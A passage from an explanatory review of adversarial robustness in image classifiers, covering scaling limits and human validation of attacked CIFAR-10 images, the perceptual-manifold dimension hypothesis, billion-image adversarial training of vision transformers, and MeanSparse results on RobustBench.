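With an unlimited network and unlimited perfect images, only the floor of 0.48 remains, which corresponds on the line to an accuracy of about 90%. The best existing generator has a floor of 0.56, which corresponds to about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that even with perfect images, a network would need about 10³⁰ FLOPs to match people, which would take 25,000 current GPUs roughly 3,000 years.

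The ceiling is much less certain than the predictions for the next few runs. Estimating it requires extending the formula from a loss of 0.70 to 0.48, a range no trained network has reached, and assuming the straight line still holds there. The formula that allows for overfitting has a floor of 0.52 with perfect images, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. A different architecture or training loss could also change the floor.

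Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether the images could explain the ceiling. Their largest network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, classified the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people also classified the originals.

On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, which was about 25% lower than their accuracy on the originals. If the people and GPT-4 had also been right about all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, the people's accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46% and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

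An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable picture of something else. Most of the others showed nothing clear. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

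The study gives good reason to doubt that 100% accuracy is attainable at 8/255, but only weak support for a limit of exactly 90%. The raters were few and belonged to the research team. Only 7.3% of the test images were invalid under the voting rule, and the raters' other errors were on images that at least some of them recognised. The attack also targeted the network, and one targeting people might have fooled them more often. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling may therefore be partly a coincidence.

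Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues showed an image of a horse that looked like either a horse or a dog after the ten-step attack used in training. The label "horse" is then misleading, but the network is still trained to predict it. They suggested removing such images from training but did not test this.

### The dimension of a class

Invalid images can't explain why the best networks still perform well below people. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) proposed that networks assign far too many different images to each class. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. If this set extends in almost every direction, any image lies close to it, and a small change is enough to move the image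 into it.

To sample the set, they started from random noise and changed the pixels along the gradient until the network was 90% confident. They then measured how many directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio

d = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 3,072 if it is equal in all the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

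The dimension d was about 3,060 for a normally trained WRN-28-10 and about 10 for real images of one class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower dimensions, but even the most robust were near 250. On ImageNet, a normally trained ResNet-50 used more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real images. More robust ImageNet networks again had lower dimensions.

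A simplified model shows why dimension could matter. For a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a D-dimensional space, the expected squared distance from a random point is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. As d rises towards D, the first term falls to zero. With the dimensions of CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50.

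This correlation does not show that high dimension causes fragility. The starting noise already varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change, the samples are still nearly the same noise, so their dimension has to be high. The measured dimension may therefore mostly reflect how easy the network is to fool. Robust networks are also only 60–70% confident on typical test images, so a 90% threshold selects unusually extreme images for them.

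In one of the most robust networks, the redesigned WRN-70-16 of Peng and colleagues, samples from the classes with the lowest dimensions were recognisable pictures of horses, dogs and deer, although each had started as noise. Salvatore and colleagues suggested that synthetic training images help by bringing the network's classes closer to the real ones. A method that reduced the dimension directly, without changing the architecture or data, would test whether a lower dimension improves robustness. The 18 networks differed in data and training as well as design, so comparing them can't show which architectures have the lowest dimension.

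### Training on a billion images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real images, so the scaling studies depended on synthetic ones. Larger real photographs are available on the web in much greater numbers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used up to 1.3 billion of them in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*.

Most web images have captions instead of class labels. Wang and colleagues turned each caption into a vector using a text encoder pretrained to place matching images and captions close together. The vision transformer learned to give an attacked image a vector close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. At test time, the vectors for the 1,000 class names serve as the classifier.

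Training in two stages kept the compute manageable. The first, longer stage used images of 112 by 112 pixels or smaller and one or two attack steps. The second, short stage used 224 by 224 pixels and three steps. On ImageNet alone, shrinking the images in the first stage cut the compute to a quarter and lowered ViT-B's accuracy under PGD-20 by only 2.0 points. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was 39.3% instead of 52.5%.

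Wang and colleagues then increased the size of the network, the dataset and the length of training. The compute figures are relative to the first row:

| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Images processed in first stage | Compute | Clean | PGD-20, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | none | 256 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
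| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 256 million | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Going from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points with ImageNet alone but 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K and longer training. More varied images also added 1.4 points for ViT-L when the number of images processed stayed the same. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula adds separate terms for size and data, so it gives the same gain from a larger network for any number of images, unlike the ViT results. But the formula describes training that uses each image once, whereas 256 million images amount to 200 passes over ImageNet.

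Extra compute raised accuracy far more in these experiments than in Debenedetti and colleagues'. Fitting a curve of the same form to the first and last rows gives an exponent of about 0.06, so ten times the compute would raise accuracy from 60% to 69%. A fit to two points is crude, but it supports the view that their exponent of 0.01 came from a shortage of data.

The best architecture also seemed to change with scale. With ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B was 1.7 points more robust than ViT-B under PGD-20. With LAION-400M, ViT-L reached 62.2% and ConvNeXt-L 58.5%. This fits the transformers' greater need for data. However, the networks grew along with the dataset, and ViT-L has about 300 million parameters, compared with about 200 million for ConvNeXt-L. Wang and colleagues had also developed the two-stage recipe on a transformer. Confirming the reversal would require comparing networks of equal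 size, each tuned separately.

The largest network, ViT-g, has a billion parameters and reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The previous best, a Swin-L, reached 78.9% and 59.6%, but ViT-g took about 12 times as much compute. Without the low-compute first stage, training ViT-g would have taken around 20 times more compute. ViT-g also reached 70.4% under an ℓ2 attack and 46.7% under an ℓ1 attack, although its training included neither. A final round of training on images of 336 by 336 pixels may account for a small part of its lead, since larger images had already helped other networks. ViT-H achieved most of the improvement with less than two-thirds of ViT-g's compute, reaching 69.8% under AutoAttack.

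### The best current results

The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from modifying a network after training. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation at the activation functions that removes small deviations of each feature from its average value. The premise is that attacks rely on many small deviations, while ordinary classification depends mainly on large ones. Applying the operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

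The same step raised a CIFAR-100 network from 42.67% to 44.78% and an ImageNet Swin-L from 59.56% to 62.12%. Part of the gain may be gradient masking, because removing small deviations also removes gradients that an attack could follow. Attacks adapted to the method reduced the gain slightly, so the AutoAttack figures are probably a little too high.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
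|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-94-16 with *MeanSparse* | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g, web-scale training | 83.9% | 71.0% |

In July 2026, Bunzel still found the *MeanSparse* network at the top of RobustBench's 98 CIFAR-10 models for the ℓ∞ budget, none of which was newer than 2024. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with a normally trained one, had the highest clean accuracy on that list, about 95.2%. The leaderboard is incomplete, however. None of its 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's study exceeded 81.5% clean accuracy, so ViT-g, with 83.9%, was not among them.
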